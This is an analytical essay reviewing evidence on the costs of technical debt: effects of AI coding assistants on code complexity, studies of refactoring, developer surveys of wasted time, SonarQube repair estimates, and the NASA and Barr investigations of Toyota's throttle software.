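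They then used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that complexity rises by 60 per cent in projects that adopt a tool and by 15 per cent in similar projects that don't. The 15 per cent is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the tool's estimated effect is the other 45 percentage points. Permanent differences between the groups don't bias this estimate because the method compares only changes. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. He and colleagues could not test this directly, but they checked that the two groups had been changing at similar rates before adoption.

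In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. The effects on the code itself lasted. On average, SonarQube's warnings rose by 30 per cent, and its measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 per cent. (The paper's discussion section twice gives the 42 per cent figure as about 25 per cent.) The proportion of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

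Much of this increase seems to come from having more code. A second model also accounted for the previous month's values and the amount of code being added. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9 per cent, making the code somewhat harder to follow.

The average effects also appeared in projects with at least ten commits a month, and they were stronger where the people who set up Cursor wrote most of the code. This makes it less likely that the results come from projects that became inactive. However, some teams may have adopted Cursor because they were about to begin a large rewrite, which would break the assumption of parallel change. The median adopter had only three contributors, and the tools date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may be quite different for large companies or newer agents.

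### Did complexity slow the projects down?

If complex code slows people down, adopters should work more slowly after their code becomes more complex. A simple correlation cannot test this, because working fast may also make code more complex. He et al. therefore predicted each month's complexity from its values two and three months earlier, and tested whether higher predicted complexity was associated with fewer lines added the following month. A sudden event this month, such as a deadline, cannot have affected the code's complexity two months ago. This technique, the generalized method of moments, is valid only if past complexity has no effect on present speed except through current complexity.

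They found that higher complexity did reduce the amount of code added later. According to the paper, doubling complexity cuts added lines by 64.5 per cent, but this appears to be a mistake. The model's coefficient is −0.718 on logarithmic scales, so doubling complexity divides the added lines by 2^0.718, or 1.645, which is a fall of 39 per cent. The same correction reduces the effect of doubling the warnings from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent.

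On the corrected figures, the 42 per cent rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22 per cent. This is a considerable slowdown, but too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. He and colleagues also think technical debt alone is an unlikely explanation, since complexity would have had to rise by roughly 300 per cent to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. A gain in speed remained in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

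Added lines are also a crude measure of progress. A team that builds the same feature in half the code has done better but counts as slower in the model. People who let an agent write large changes may also understand them poorly, so some of the slowdown the model attributes to complexity could be cognitive debt, which repository records don't measure.

### Who does the extra work

The people who add code quickly are not always the ones who have to deal with it later. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after the preview release of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in June 2021. It compared projects in the programming languages that Copilot officially supported at first with projects in other languages. Teams chose their languages long before Copilot existed, so this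 comparison is less likely to be biased than one based on which teams decided to adopt the tool.

Commits rose by 43.5 per cent among the contributors who had previously done least. Core contributors reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and made 19 per cent fewer commits of their own. Proposed changes needed 2.4 per cent more rework before the projects accepted them.

Xu and colleagues' reading of the rework as a sign of technical debt is doubtful, because newcomers' code needs more correction with or without AI, and rework before acceptance may well prevent debt. Their evidence of a shift in who does the work is more convincing. If that shift is typical, the average time per change will understate the interest on technical debt, because the extra hours fall on the few people who know the system best and have the least time to spare.

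### How long flaws in AI-written code last

The total extra work a flaw causes depends on how long it stays in the code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits whose records named one of five AI assistants as an author, drawn from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis on the code just before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then checked whether those problems remained in the project's latest version.

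Only 9.1 per cent of the commits introduced problems that the tools could detect, but those commits introduced 484,366 problems, or about 17 each. Code smells made up 89 per cent of these problems. The most common smell was code that catches every error without distinguishing between them, which can make a failure very hard to diagnose because the program keeps running as if nothing had happened.

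Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 per cent remained in the latest version. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8 per cent) and those less than three months old (21.3 per cent). If the groups are comparable, projects tend to remove a problem early or leave it alone. Some problems may also have disappeared because somebody replaced the surrounding code, which would fit the view that code is becoming disposable.

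These numbers are approximate. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 14 per cent of the reported problems were false alarms, and in about 15 per cent of cases the software was wrong about whether a problem had survived. The problems also vary greatly in severity. An unused variable is usually harmless, but an undefined variable that an AI agent introduced into the web-scraping tool Firecrawl could crash the program, and it remained for 42 days.

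AI-authored commits also removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. The margin is too small to mean much, because Liu and colleagues counted new problems only on lines that the commit had changed, but counted problems that disappeared whether or not their lines had changed. But the commits introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed.

These results don't show whether people would have done better, because the study has no comparable figures for commits that people wrote alone. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to make this comparison by having agents redo fixes that programmers made before 2021, starting from the same code and issue description.

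## Whether refactoring existing code reduces defects and effort

Even if badly written files cause all the extra defects and delays that Tornhill and Borg found in them, it doesn't follow that a team should clean them up. Writing legible code could be worthwhile even if cleaning up illegible code is not. Someone who cleans up a file years later has to work out what it is for, which its original writer already knew, and then change code that works. The cleanup can also save effort only over whatever life the system has left.

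### What a refactoring changes

Here is an invented function that works out the price of an order:

```
def price(items, country):
    t = sum(items)
    if t > 100:
        t = t * 0.95
    if country == "UK":
        t = t * 1.2
    return t
```

A programmer could apply a common refactoring called Extract Method, which moves a piece of a long function into a new function with a name that explains its purpose:

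```
def price(items, country):
    total = sum(items)
    total = apply_bulk_discount(total)
    total = add_sales_tax(total, country)
    return total

def apply_bulk_discount(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.95
    return total

def add_sales_tax(total, country):
    if country == "UK":
        return total * 1.2
    return total
```

Both versions give the same prices. The second is nearly twice as long, but a reader can see the steps without working through the arithmetic, and a programmer who has to change the tax knows where to look.

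The refactoring is easy to get wrong. If the programmer adds the tax before the discount, a £90 order from the UK comes to £108 with tax, qualifies for a discount it shouldn't get, and costs £102.60. A £150 order costs £171 either way, so a test using only that order would miss the bug. *When does a Refactoring Induce Bugs?*, by Bavota, De Carluccio and colleagues, describes a real case in ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams. Somebody swapped two instructions during an Extract Method, and from then on the program added each new diagram to its list but didn't select it.

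### The Windows 7 study

The best-known evidence in favour of refactoring comes from Microsoft, where one team spent several years refactoring Windows. For *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) interviewed six key members of the team and measured the results. The parts of Windows depended on each other so heavily that changing one could force people to retest many others. The team sorted Windows' binaries (its program files and libraries) into layers, then moved functions between binaries to remove unwanted dependencies and set up an automatic check that stopped other developers from adding new ones.

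Kim and colleagues counted the defects that caused failures in Windows Vista and its successor, Windows 7, in the first six months after each release. The team refactoring Windows kept its work on separate branches of the version-control system, so the researchers could tell refactoring from other changes, which most studies can do only roughly. The reduction in defects was 12.2 per cent greater in the quarter of binaries that the team had refactored most than in modified binaries in general. The most refactored binaries also gained new dependencies more slowly.

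The result for defects is weaker than it looks, because the 12.2 per cent seems to compare reductions in the number of defects, not percentage reductions. The most refactored fifth of the binaries had 41.6 per cent of Windows 7's defects, about twice their share. If they lost only 12 per cent more defects than average and ended with twice the average number, their defects fell by a smaller proportion than those of the other binaries. Kim and colleagues report that the team did not single out binaries with many Vista defects, but this is hard to reconcile with the 41.6 per cent, because binaries that started with an average number and lost more than average should have ended with less than their share.

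The team's changes reached about 95 per cent of the binaries, which also left hardly any untouched code to compare with. The researchers claim only a correlation. But the work may have taken little effort, as only about 2 per cent of the people who changed Windows 7's code worked on the refactoring branches. The team's main aim was to let Microsoft reuse parts of Windows in new products more quickly, a benefit that defect counts don't measure.

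A later version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits at Microsoft*, found that the 5 per cent of modules the team had favoured most for refactoring lost more dependencies than the rest but also grew more. Larger files took longer to work on in the experiment by Sjøberg and colleagues, so this growth may have cancelled part of the gain.

Sigmund, Gall and Ratzinger (2008) provide some further support in *On the relation of refactorings and software defect prediction*, a study of five open-source projects. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, defects fell after periods in which programmers refactored more. Refactoring may not be the cause, because teams may refactor most when they are not rushing to add features, and adding fewer features introduces fewer defects.

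### Bugs that follow refactoring

Bavota and colleagues looked for bugs caused by refactoring in 63 releases of three Java projects, Ant, ArgoUML and Xerces. A tool compared each release with the one before and identified 15,008 possible refactorings, of which two master's students confirmed 12,922. To find the changes that caused bugs, the researchers used an algorithm called SZZ, which takes the lines edited to fix a bug and looks up the previous change to those lines. By this method, 15 per cent of the refactored classes had a change that later needed a fix.

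Refactoring probably did not cause most of these bugs. The researchers counted a class if it had a refactoring and a bug-inducing change between the same two releases, even if the two were unrelated. Replacing a bare number, such as the 0.95 in the example, with a named constant is one of the safest refactorings, yet 16 per cent of the classes where programmers did it later needed a fix. If that is roughly the background rate, Extract Method, at 21 per cent, adds perhaps five percentage points. Among the types that Bavota and colleagues classed as harmful, moving a function from specialized classes up to the general class they inherit from had the highest rate, at 40 per cent, but this comes from only 15 classes.

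Bavota and colleagues conclude that refactored classes were generally no more likely than others to have a bug-inducing change, but their data are less reassuring. In 37 of the 59 releases they list, no class had a bug-inducing change, so no difference could have appeared. In the other 22, refactored classes did significantly worse in 11 and significantly better in none. This doesn't show that refactoring is riskier than other programming, because every refactored class had changed since the previous release, while many of the others presumably had not and so could not have acquired new bugs.

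A fairer test would compare refactoring with other kinds of change. Weißgerber and Diehl (2006), in *Are Refactorings Less Error-prone Than Other Changes?*, tried this on the histories of ArgoUML, the text editor jEdit and the testing tool JUnit. For each day, they calculated the share of changed code that involved refactoring and the number of bug reports opened that day and over the next five days. Bug reports rose after some periods of heavy refactoring, but not after most.

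None of the three projects in the study had a day of pure refactoring. The closest was a day in 2005 when refactoring affected 98.4 per cent of the code that ArgoUML's developers changed. Bug reports rose noticeably afterwards, but the developers had also added a word-wrap feature that day, which may have caused the increase.

Researchers cannot rely on programmers' labels to separate refactoring from other edits. In a survey of 328 Microsoft engineers, Kim and colleagues found that 46 per cent did not mention keeping the program's behaviour the same when they defined refactoring. This is a problem for *Which Refactoring Reduces Bug Rate?*, which identifies refactorings from commit messages alone. It reports, based on millions of commits, that refactoring slows the decay of code. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on predicting which changes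 will cause defects has largely ignored refactoring, although programmers often mix it with other edits.

Teams also often choose to refactor code that is already giving them trouble, which can bias a study in either direction. Refactored code may look worse than other code because it was worse to begin with. But if researchers compare the same code before and after refactoring, refactoring may look more effective than it is, because a file that has had unusually many problems one year will probably have fewer the next, even if nobody refactors it.

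### Controlled experiments

An experiment can avoid these biases because the researchers decide who works on refactored code. Wilking, Khan and Kowalewski (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Refactoring*, had 12 students write a simple game in C. They encouraged half to refactor as they went along and the other half to document their code. The researchers then timed the students as they fixed planted bugs and added new features. The refactoring group had a slight advantage in fixing bugs, but it was not statistically significant. For adding features, the time spent on refactoring seems to have outweighed any benefit.

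With six people in each group, an experiment has only about a one in four chance of detecting even an effect statisticians conventionally call large. The control group was also making its code more legible, by documenting it, so the experiment did not compare refactoring with leaving the code alone.

Kannangara and Wijayanayake (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Impact of Refactoring on Internal and External Measures*, came closer to testing whether refactoring is worth the effort. They refactored a small C# application to remove code smells, then had one group of students work with the original and another with the refactored version, answering questions about the code and fixing planted bugs. According to DevX, the refactored version scored lower for ease of analysis, took longer to fix and ran more slowly, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The maintainability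 index, a score that Microsoft's Visual Studio computes from the code, did improve, according to ADTmag's *Study Questions Code Refactoring* (2015), so a team that looked only at that score would have judged the refactoring a success.

Small programs are a poor test of refactoring. A student can read all of a short application, and splitting it into more functions mainly makes the student jump between them more. Nobody can read all of a million-line system, so a function name like add_sales_tax may save a programmer from opening the function.

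Many practitioners did not believe the result. In *Measuring Refactoring Benefits*, Ó Cinnéide, Yamashita and Counsell report that members of a LinkedIn group of over 3,000 software professionals largely vilified the paper. In their own survey of the evidence, they still find no clear link between refactoring and better overall quality. They chose the studies from their own experience rather than by a systematic search, but included results on both sides.

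One of those studies suggests that refactoring can reduce effort while increasing defects. In the open-source projects Eclipse, jEdit and Columba, programmers fixed bugs faster after refactoring the interfaces between parts of the code. But the rate of bugs rose, and the refactoring had caused about half of the bugs. In terms of the break-even condition, s went up and q went down, so measuring only one of them would have been misleading.

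### How long the effects last

Both experiments ended soon after the refactoring, and Weißgerber and Diehl followed each day's changes for less than a week. Researchers can notice a new bug in that time, but they can't tell whether later changes become easier. In *Analyzing the ripple effects of refactoring*, Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier research for such short follow-up and track 853,573 refactorings in Apache Software Foundation projects over much longer periods.

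Researchers estimated how much of the code produced by each refactoring survived later refactorings of the same type in the same class. Most effects lasted fewer than ten later refactorings, although those of some structural refactorings lasted more than 190. Refactorings whose effects lasted 9 to 19 offered the best balance between stability and cost, while longer-lasting ones became more prone to defects.

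This measures how long the text survives, not how long it helps anyone. If a programmer replaces a clear name with a clearer one, the first renaming counts as having faded, though the code is no harder to read. The number of known defects in long-lasting code may also be partly due to the extra time people have had to find them.

### Cleaning frequently changed files first

The engineers in the Microsoft survey estimated that they spent about 13 hours a month on refactoring, or 8 per cent of a 160-hour month. They were probably keener on it than most engineers, because Kim and colleagues surveyed only people who had used the word in their commit messages. Refactoring makes up for this time only if it saves at least as much on other work, and whether it does depends on how often people return to the code they cleaned.

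Imagine a system with 100 messy files that the owner plans to replace in four years. Each file takes two days to clean, and cleaning it saves a fifth of a day on every later change. Programmers change ten of the files 15 times a year each, and the other 90 once every two years:

| Files cleaned | Cost | Saving per year | Net result after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 busy files | 20 days | 30 days | gain of 100 days |
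| The 90 quiet files | 180 days | 9 days | loss of 144 days |
| All 100 files | 200 days | 39 days | loss of 44 days |

It takes eight months to recover the time spent cleaning the frequently changed files, but it would take 20 years for the rarely changed ones. Averaged over all 100 files, refactoring would appear to waste time, even though a tenth of the work was well worth doing. This may be one reason the evidence is so mixed, since few studies separate refactorings by how often people later change the code. A coding agent that made cleanup faster would make it worthwhile for some of the less frequently changed files too, unless checking the agent's work took up the time saved.

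Defects are also concentrated in code that changes often. In Windows 7, the 20 per cent of binaries that developers had modified most contained 55 per cent of the post-release defects. Kim and colleagues did not test whether refactoring those binaries first would have removed more defects, but a team that does so has more defects to prevent. Refactoring a file that has run unchanged for years may even leave it with more defects, because users have probably already found most of its bugs.

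The number of past changes is only a rough guide to which files are worth cleaning up. A file may have changed 50 times last year for a project that is now finished. Conversely, Ó Cinnéide and colleagues report that the Microsoft researchers suggested the modules most in need of refactoring may change little because developers are afraid to touch them. If programmers keep building workarounds elsewhere to avoid a module, the extra work appears in the history of other files. A team can find such modules by asking its programmers which changes they have been putting off.

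## Surveys and estimates of what technical debt costs

Programmers can also roughly estimate the interest on all of a system's technical debt. Nobody has built the same system without the debt, so researchers can only estimate how much longer the work takes. They ask developers for regular reports over several weeks, send a one-off questionnaire, or apply a formula to static analysis results. The most often quoted estimates are that developers waste 23, 36 or 42 per cent of their time.

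### Reports twice a week

Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, followed 43 developers at six companies for seven weeks. Twice a week, each developer reported the percentage of development time they had wasted because of technical debt since the last survey. The average was 23.1 per cent and the median 17 per cent. Six developers reported wasting more than half their time, which pulled the average up. Company averages ranged from 18 to 52 per cent, so a company that assumes 23 per cent could be wrong by a factor of two.

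The developers usually had to remember only about three working days, which is easier than remembering a year. But they still had to guess how long the work would have taken without the debt. The researchers had also given them material explaining what technical debt is, which probably made their answers more comparable but may also have made them notice debt more.

Besker and colleagues repeated the survey with 47 developers at a German company and got an average of 28.5 per cent wasted time and a median of 20 per cent. This time each developer reported on only one major piece of work, which took up 58 per cent of their working time on average, so the waste in the rest of their time is unknown. Extra testing had the strongest link with wasted time in the first group but one of the weakest in the second.

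The 23 per cent is probably not all interest. The activities developers could select included extra refactoring needed for new work, which reduces the principal if the code stays better afterwards. Some developers may also have counted ordinary maintenance. In a follow-up interview, one developer called 25 per cent reasonable for "maintaining old code", while a manager called a similar figure unacceptable.

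### One-off questionnaires

The 36 per cent comes from an earlier survey by the same researchers, *The Pricey Bill of Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2017). It covered 258 people in software, about half of them developers and the rest mostly architects and managers. The respondents ranked 11 kinds of problem and estimated how much of the overall development time these problems wasted. The researchers told them to leave out time spent fixing or managing the problems, and to count only time lost to them while adding to, changing or trying to understand the system.

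This estimate is higher than the later study's, even though it excludes refactoring and so defines waste more narrowly. The list of problems was broad, though, and included tense relations between people involved in a project. People may also remember their worst weeks when they estimate a whole project at once. The mix of jobs doesn't explain the difference, because developers alone gave an average of 35 per cent.

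People working on systems less than two years old estimated the waste at 34 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for systems over twenty years old. This is a surprisingly small rise if interest builds up as a system ages. Either debt does most of its harm very early, or many people answer "about a third" regardless of the system. Besker and colleagues then presented the results to 32 practitioners in group interviews, and nearly all agreed. But the practitioners had seen the average before giving their opinion, so their agreement adds little evidence.

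The 42 per cent comes from Stripe's *The Developer Coefficient* (2018). Stripe, a payments company, and the polling firm Harris Poll surveyed over 1,000 developers and over 1,000 executives in five countries. The developers estimated that developers at their company worked 41.1 hours a week and wasted 17.3 of them on maintenance, which is 42 per cent. Stripe defined maintenance as dealing with bad code and errors, debugging, refactoring and modifying. Modifying existing code would be a large part of any programmer's job even if all the code were perfectly legible.

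Another answer in the same survey suggests that the developers did not regard all this time as lost. They rated their company's developers as 68.4 per cent productive, where 100 per cent meant perfectly productive. That is a loss of 31.6 per cent from all causes, less than the 42 per cent supposedly wasted on maintenance alone.

When Stripe asked specifically about technical debt, the average answer was 13.5 hours a week. Stripe attributes the other 3.8 hours to "bad code", and seems to have calculated this by subtraction. Those 3.8 hours are 9.25 per cent of the working week, and Stripe multiplied that percentage by the $918 billion it estimated the world's developers produce in a year. This is the origin of the widely repeated claim that bad code costs $85 billion a year.

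### Why a company cannot save 42 per cent

*Business costs of technical debt*, a brochure from CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, combines two of these figures into a range and states that the average organization wastes "23-42%" of its development time. The two figures measure different things, because Stripe counted debugging and ordinary changes while Besker and colleagues asked only about time lost to technical debt.

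Adding the figures makes even less sense. Besker and colleagues cite another survey, by Martini and colleagues, in which people estimated that managing technical debt took 25 per cent of development time. The 36 per cent excludes managing debt, but adding the two to get 61 per cent is still unreliable, because different people answered the surveys and may have drawn the line between suffering from debt and managing it in different places. Adding Stripe's figure as well would bring the total to an impossible 103 per cent.

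Tornhill and Borg cite the 42 per cent as a sign of untapped potential in the software industry. There probably is some, but a company recovers only the time lost to the debt it removes, and first has to spend time removing it. Developers in these surveys also blamed missing tests, poor infrastructure and badly specified requirements, which would still slow them down if the code were easy to read.

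### Calculating principal and interest

Companies that sell static analysis tools estimate the cost of technical debt from the amount of code. Gupta, in *New research from Sonar on cost of technical debt*, puts it at $306,000 a year for a project of a million lines, based on more than 200 projects. Gupta was the chief marketing officer of Sonar, which makes SonarQube. He equates this sum with 5,500 hours of developers' time spent on repairs, or about 20 seconds per line at $56 an hour. Gupta presents it as a yearly cost, like interest, but the cost of repairs is the principal of the debt.

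Suppose that a company has a million lines of code, that repairing the debt takes 5,500 hours, and that each developer works 1,700 hours a year. If technical debt wastes 23 per cent of that time, 20 developers lose 7,820 hours a year between them. The repairs might not recover all of this, because SonarQube detects only violations of its rules. The table shows how long the repairs take to pay for themselves if they remove all of the waste or, to pick a number, a fifth of it:

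| Developers | Share of waste removed | Hours saved per year | Time to recover 5,500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | all | 7,820 | 8 months |
| 20 | one fifth | 1,564 | 3.5 years |
| 5 | all | 1,955 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | one fifth | 391 | 14 years |

The code and the repairs are the same in all four rows. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the investment is clearly worthwhile for the company in the first row, but the company in the last row never recovers it. An estimate based only on lines of code would be the same for all four companies. The calculation optimistically assumes that no new debt appears.

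Other models try to estimate interest from code quality. Nugroho and colleagues gave systems a star rating and projected their interest over ten years. According to Besker and colleagues, the interest grew steadily for three-star systems and almost steadily for four-star ones, but the calculations relied partly on assumed values and covered only the kinds of debt that code metrics can detect.

### Checking the repair times

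SonarQube calculates a whole system's technical debt by adding up repair times, which include the time needed to understand the code. Sonar's *SQALE the ultimate quality model to assess technical debt* describes the company's original debt calculation as a simple model meant to give managers and developers a common language for talking about code quality.

Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020) compared SonarQube's estimates of repair time with the actual times in *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time*. They had 81 final-year computer science students in Italy fix rule violations in 21 open-source Java projects, each with more than 10,000 lines of code. The students worked in teams of two to five and had to raise each project to SonarQube's top rating for reliability, security and maintainability. SonarQube's estimates were inaccurate, and most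 were too high.

The students were working on other people's code, so professionals who know their own system might be even faster. But the students had to achieve a rating, which may have encouraged them to make any small edit that removed the warning. Repairing many similar violations in a row is also quicker than repairing one in the middle of other work. If SonarQube's estimates are too high in companies as well, the 5,500 hours in the example may be too many.

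Even accurate repair times would not be enough to decide what to repair. An unused import (a line that loads a library the program never uses) takes a minute to delete but does almost no harm if it stays. A confusing division of the system into parts might take three weeks to repair, but add a day to every change if it stays. SonarQube equates a violation's debt with its repair time, so it has no separate estimate of interest.

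Researchers have also tried to validate formulas for interest, but often by comparing them with expert opinion. Ampatzoglou, Michailidis and colleagues calculated when the debt in a company's modules would become unsustainable, and their results correlated strongly with the experts' opinions. *The magnificent seven* (2017) describes a tool for rating the severity of interest. Researchers tested it on nine debts in three teams by comparing its results with people's intuitive estimates. A company can use a formula that agrees with its experts to apply their judgement to thousands of files, but if the experts overestimate the interest, the formula will overestimate it too.

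### Google's search for a metric

In *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt*, Jaspan and Green (2023) describe how Google tried to find out whether it could detect technical debt without asking anyone. Its researchers first asked engineers what they meant by the term, and arrived at ten categories. The most common hindrance was migration (moving code from an old technology to a new one), followed by poor documentation, poor testing and poor code quality. Another category was a team's lack of expertise, for instance because people had left or the team had inherited somebody else's code. This is very close to cognitive debt, so surveys of technical debt may partly measure lost understanding.

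The researchers then tested 117 metrics that might reveal three of the categories (decaying code, missing expertise and migrations). For example, code with many "TODO" notes, which programmers leave to mark unfinished work, might be decaying, and a team might lack expertise if people who had since left wrote much of its code.

None of the metrics predicted what engineers reported, and models based on single metrics explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in their answers. A machine-learning model that combined the metrics did better. When it identified a problem, it was right more than 80 per cent of the time, but it found only 10 to 25 per cent of the problems engineers reported. Google could use such a model to choose some code to clean up, but not to conclude that the rest is fine.

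The researchers used only metrics they already had, so better ones may exist. But Jaspan and Green suggest a deeper reason for the failure: engineers judge a system by comparing it with what it could be. Their example is a program written in Python 2, an old version of the programming language, which becomes a debt once Python 3 is the preferred version. The program itself hasn't changed, so no measurement of it alone could detect the debt.

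Google therefore still relies on its survey, which also has weaknesses. The company invites a third of its engineers each quarter and about a third of those respond, so a team of 100 may produce only nine or ten answers. After four years of training, new tools and advice on managing debt, the share of engineers who felt at least moderately hindered by it fell substantially, the largest shift in five years of the survey. The effort may well have worked, but there was no comparison group, and engineers who have learned that some debt is sensible may complain less about the same code.

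### Figures a company can use in a budget

The averages of 23, 36 and 42 per cent are good evidence that many developers feel slowed down. Sonar's *Why technical debt is still your team's biggest productivity drain* adds to that evidence, with 41 per cent of developers naming managing technical debt as a top source of toil. None of these figures is a sound basis for a budget, which depends on how much time a particular cleanup would save. SonarQube's repair times are more useful, as a rough and probably high estimate of how long it takes to remove rule violations.

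Researchers are still seeking better estimates of the savings. *Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Development Effort in Software Projects* (2025) examines how much extra work debt causes when teams build new features, and at what point in that work they refactor. The researchers' long-term goal is a framework for deciding how to manage debt.

A company could give its own developers Besker and colleagues' survey before and after it cleans up one module. Suppose the share of time developers report wasting falls from 30 to 20 per cent in that module and from 30 to 27 per cent in a similar one that nobody cleaned. The cleanup's estimated effect is a reduction of seven percentage points, or about 600 hours a year for five developers who work on the module full time. If the cleanup took 300 hours, the company would recover that time in six months.

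The developers would know which module the company had cleaned and might report the improvement they hoped for, so it would be wise to check how long their tasks took as well. Besker and colleagues found that each report took only a couple of minutes, but most developers still disliked the idea of reporting wasted time to their managers indefinitely. Developers would more readily agree to report for a few weeks before and after the cleanup.

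## The investigations of Toyota's throttle software and Knight Capital's trading loss

Surveys of wasted time provide almost no evidence about disasters, because a disaster is unlikely to happen during the few weeks when developers are filling in forms. The most detailed evidence on the losses from rare incidents, q in the break-even condition, comes from investigations of single failures.

An investigation can show how a flaw led to harm, or could have, but not how often such flaws cause harm. Suppose investigators study ten software disasters and find badly structured code in nine of them. If nine in ten systems that never caused a disaster have equally bad structure, the structure made no difference, but investigators seldom look at systems that didn't fail. They also know the outcome, so a shortcut that thousands of companies take without harm can look reckless at the one company it ruined.

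### NASA's review of Toyota's throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve with sensors, a motor and software. The valve controls air intake, and so how much power the engine produces. Some Toyota drivers reported unwanted acceleration. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA gave its answer in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

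Between 2000 and 2010, NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes of car. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. NASA warned that voluntary reports may not give accurate rates, and complaints rose whenever the subject was in the news. After Toyota introduced electronic throttles, complaints rose slightly for some models and fell for others, which is weak evidence against an electronic cause.

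NASA's software team spent four months on the code of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. It found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, and NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers described. But NASA added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", and it kept an undetected software malfunction on its list of hypothetical causes. The *Toyota Quality Report*, by a panel that reviewed the company, left out this caution and said the tests had revealed no software errors that could have resulted in unintended acceleration.

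### Why the code was hard to check

By some measures, the Camry's code was tidy. NASA counted nearly one line of comments for every line of code, and every variable's name began with letters that showed its type and where the program could use it. A static analysis tool produced 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, a level that NASA associates with a well-managed development process.

The code also had 9,273 global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. (Elsewhere in the same appendix, NASA counts 11,528.) Global variables are dangerous when many tasks share one processor, because an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one. For example, a task might read a counter that stands at 10, to add 1 to it. Before it saves the result, another task interrupts and resets the counter to 0. The first task then resumes and saves 11, which wipes out the reset. The interruption has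 to fall within a tiny fraction of a second, so engineers could test the car for weeks and never see the error.

A programmer can prevent this by briefly blocking interruptions, but first has to find out which tasks use the variable. NASA estimated that checking every shared variable by hand, at five to ten minutes each, would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota told NASA that it had done such an inspection, and NASA found no discrepancies in a small random sample. But NASA found tasks of different urgency sharing variables without blocking interruptions, apparently against Toyota's own rules.

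Those weeks of checking were extra work caused by technical debt, and a team would have to repeat at least some of it whenever it changed how tasks share data. NASA's preferred remedy, using fewer global variables, would have saved Toyota work even if no car had ever accelerated by itself.

Despite the strict naming convention, one quantity had 1,002 different names in the code, and the name "sts_flags1" referred to 57 different objects. A programmer who searches for a variable's name to find every task that changes it would miss the tasks that use another name. NASA concluded that such practices can make problems hard to diagnose and fix.

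NASA could not finish analyzing one algorithm, which learns what sensor reading means that the driver has released the pedal. NASA tried to verify it with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible sequence of events in a model of a program. Toyota's description of the algorithm had only a few inputs, but its tests used about 35, and the nine files involved referred to 1,255 global variables defined elsewhere. A realistic model of everything that could influence the algorithm might have taken months to build, so NASA recorded the result as inconclusive and tested cars instead. The tangled code was one obstacle, and another was that Toyota had no simulation of the whole vehicle that NASA could use.

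### Complexity and coding rules

Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, later examined the code for people who were suing Toyota. He and his colleagues had access to it for about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he prepared for a 2013 trial, reported 67 functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 50. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each "if" adds 1. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored over 100.

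Testing each independent path through that function would take over 100 tests, and the paths can also combine. Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row allow about a million combinations, so a fault that needs one particular combination can easily survive testing. Barr called functions above 50 "untestable" and those above 100 unmaintainable, but these labels are conventions that don't come from measured failure rates. Complexity also tends to rise with length, so it has the same confounding problem as the structural measures that El Emam and colleagues studied.

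Barr also found more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing car software in C. The total is not very informative, because a few rules can account for most violations. NASA had checked 35 of the rules and found about 7,100 violations, 99 per cent of them involving three rules about macros, a kind of shorthand in C.

One important rule forbids recursion, in which a function calls itself. Each call takes up space in an area of memory called the stack until the function finishes, so recursion makes it hard to work out how much space the program could need. If the stack overflows, the program may write over other data.

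According to Barr, Toyota told NASA that the program would use at most 41 per cent of its stack. He calculated 94 per cent, before allowing for recursion. He says that Toyota's engineers had overlooked about 350 functions and the space used by the operating system. If he is right, even the people responsible for the code badly misunderstood how it behaved, and NASA relied on what they said.

### Fail-safes that could stop together

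All software has bugs, so a car also needs ways to contain them. Toyota's software kept second copies of important variables and switched to a low-power mode if a pedal sensor failed. A circuit called a watchdog timer restarted the computer if the software stopped sending it signals, and a second processor monitored the first.

Barr argued that one fault could defeat all of the safeguards. The most important of the software's 24 tasks, called Task X in the trial documents, calculated the throttle command and also ran all five fail-safe modes and most of the diagnostic codes. If corrupted memory stopped Task X, another task would keep holding the throttle at the last commanded angle, and the code meant to detect the failure would no longer be running. The watchdog could not detect the failure of most tasks, because a hardware timer kept sending it the signal for them. The software also kept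 no second copy of the throttle command.

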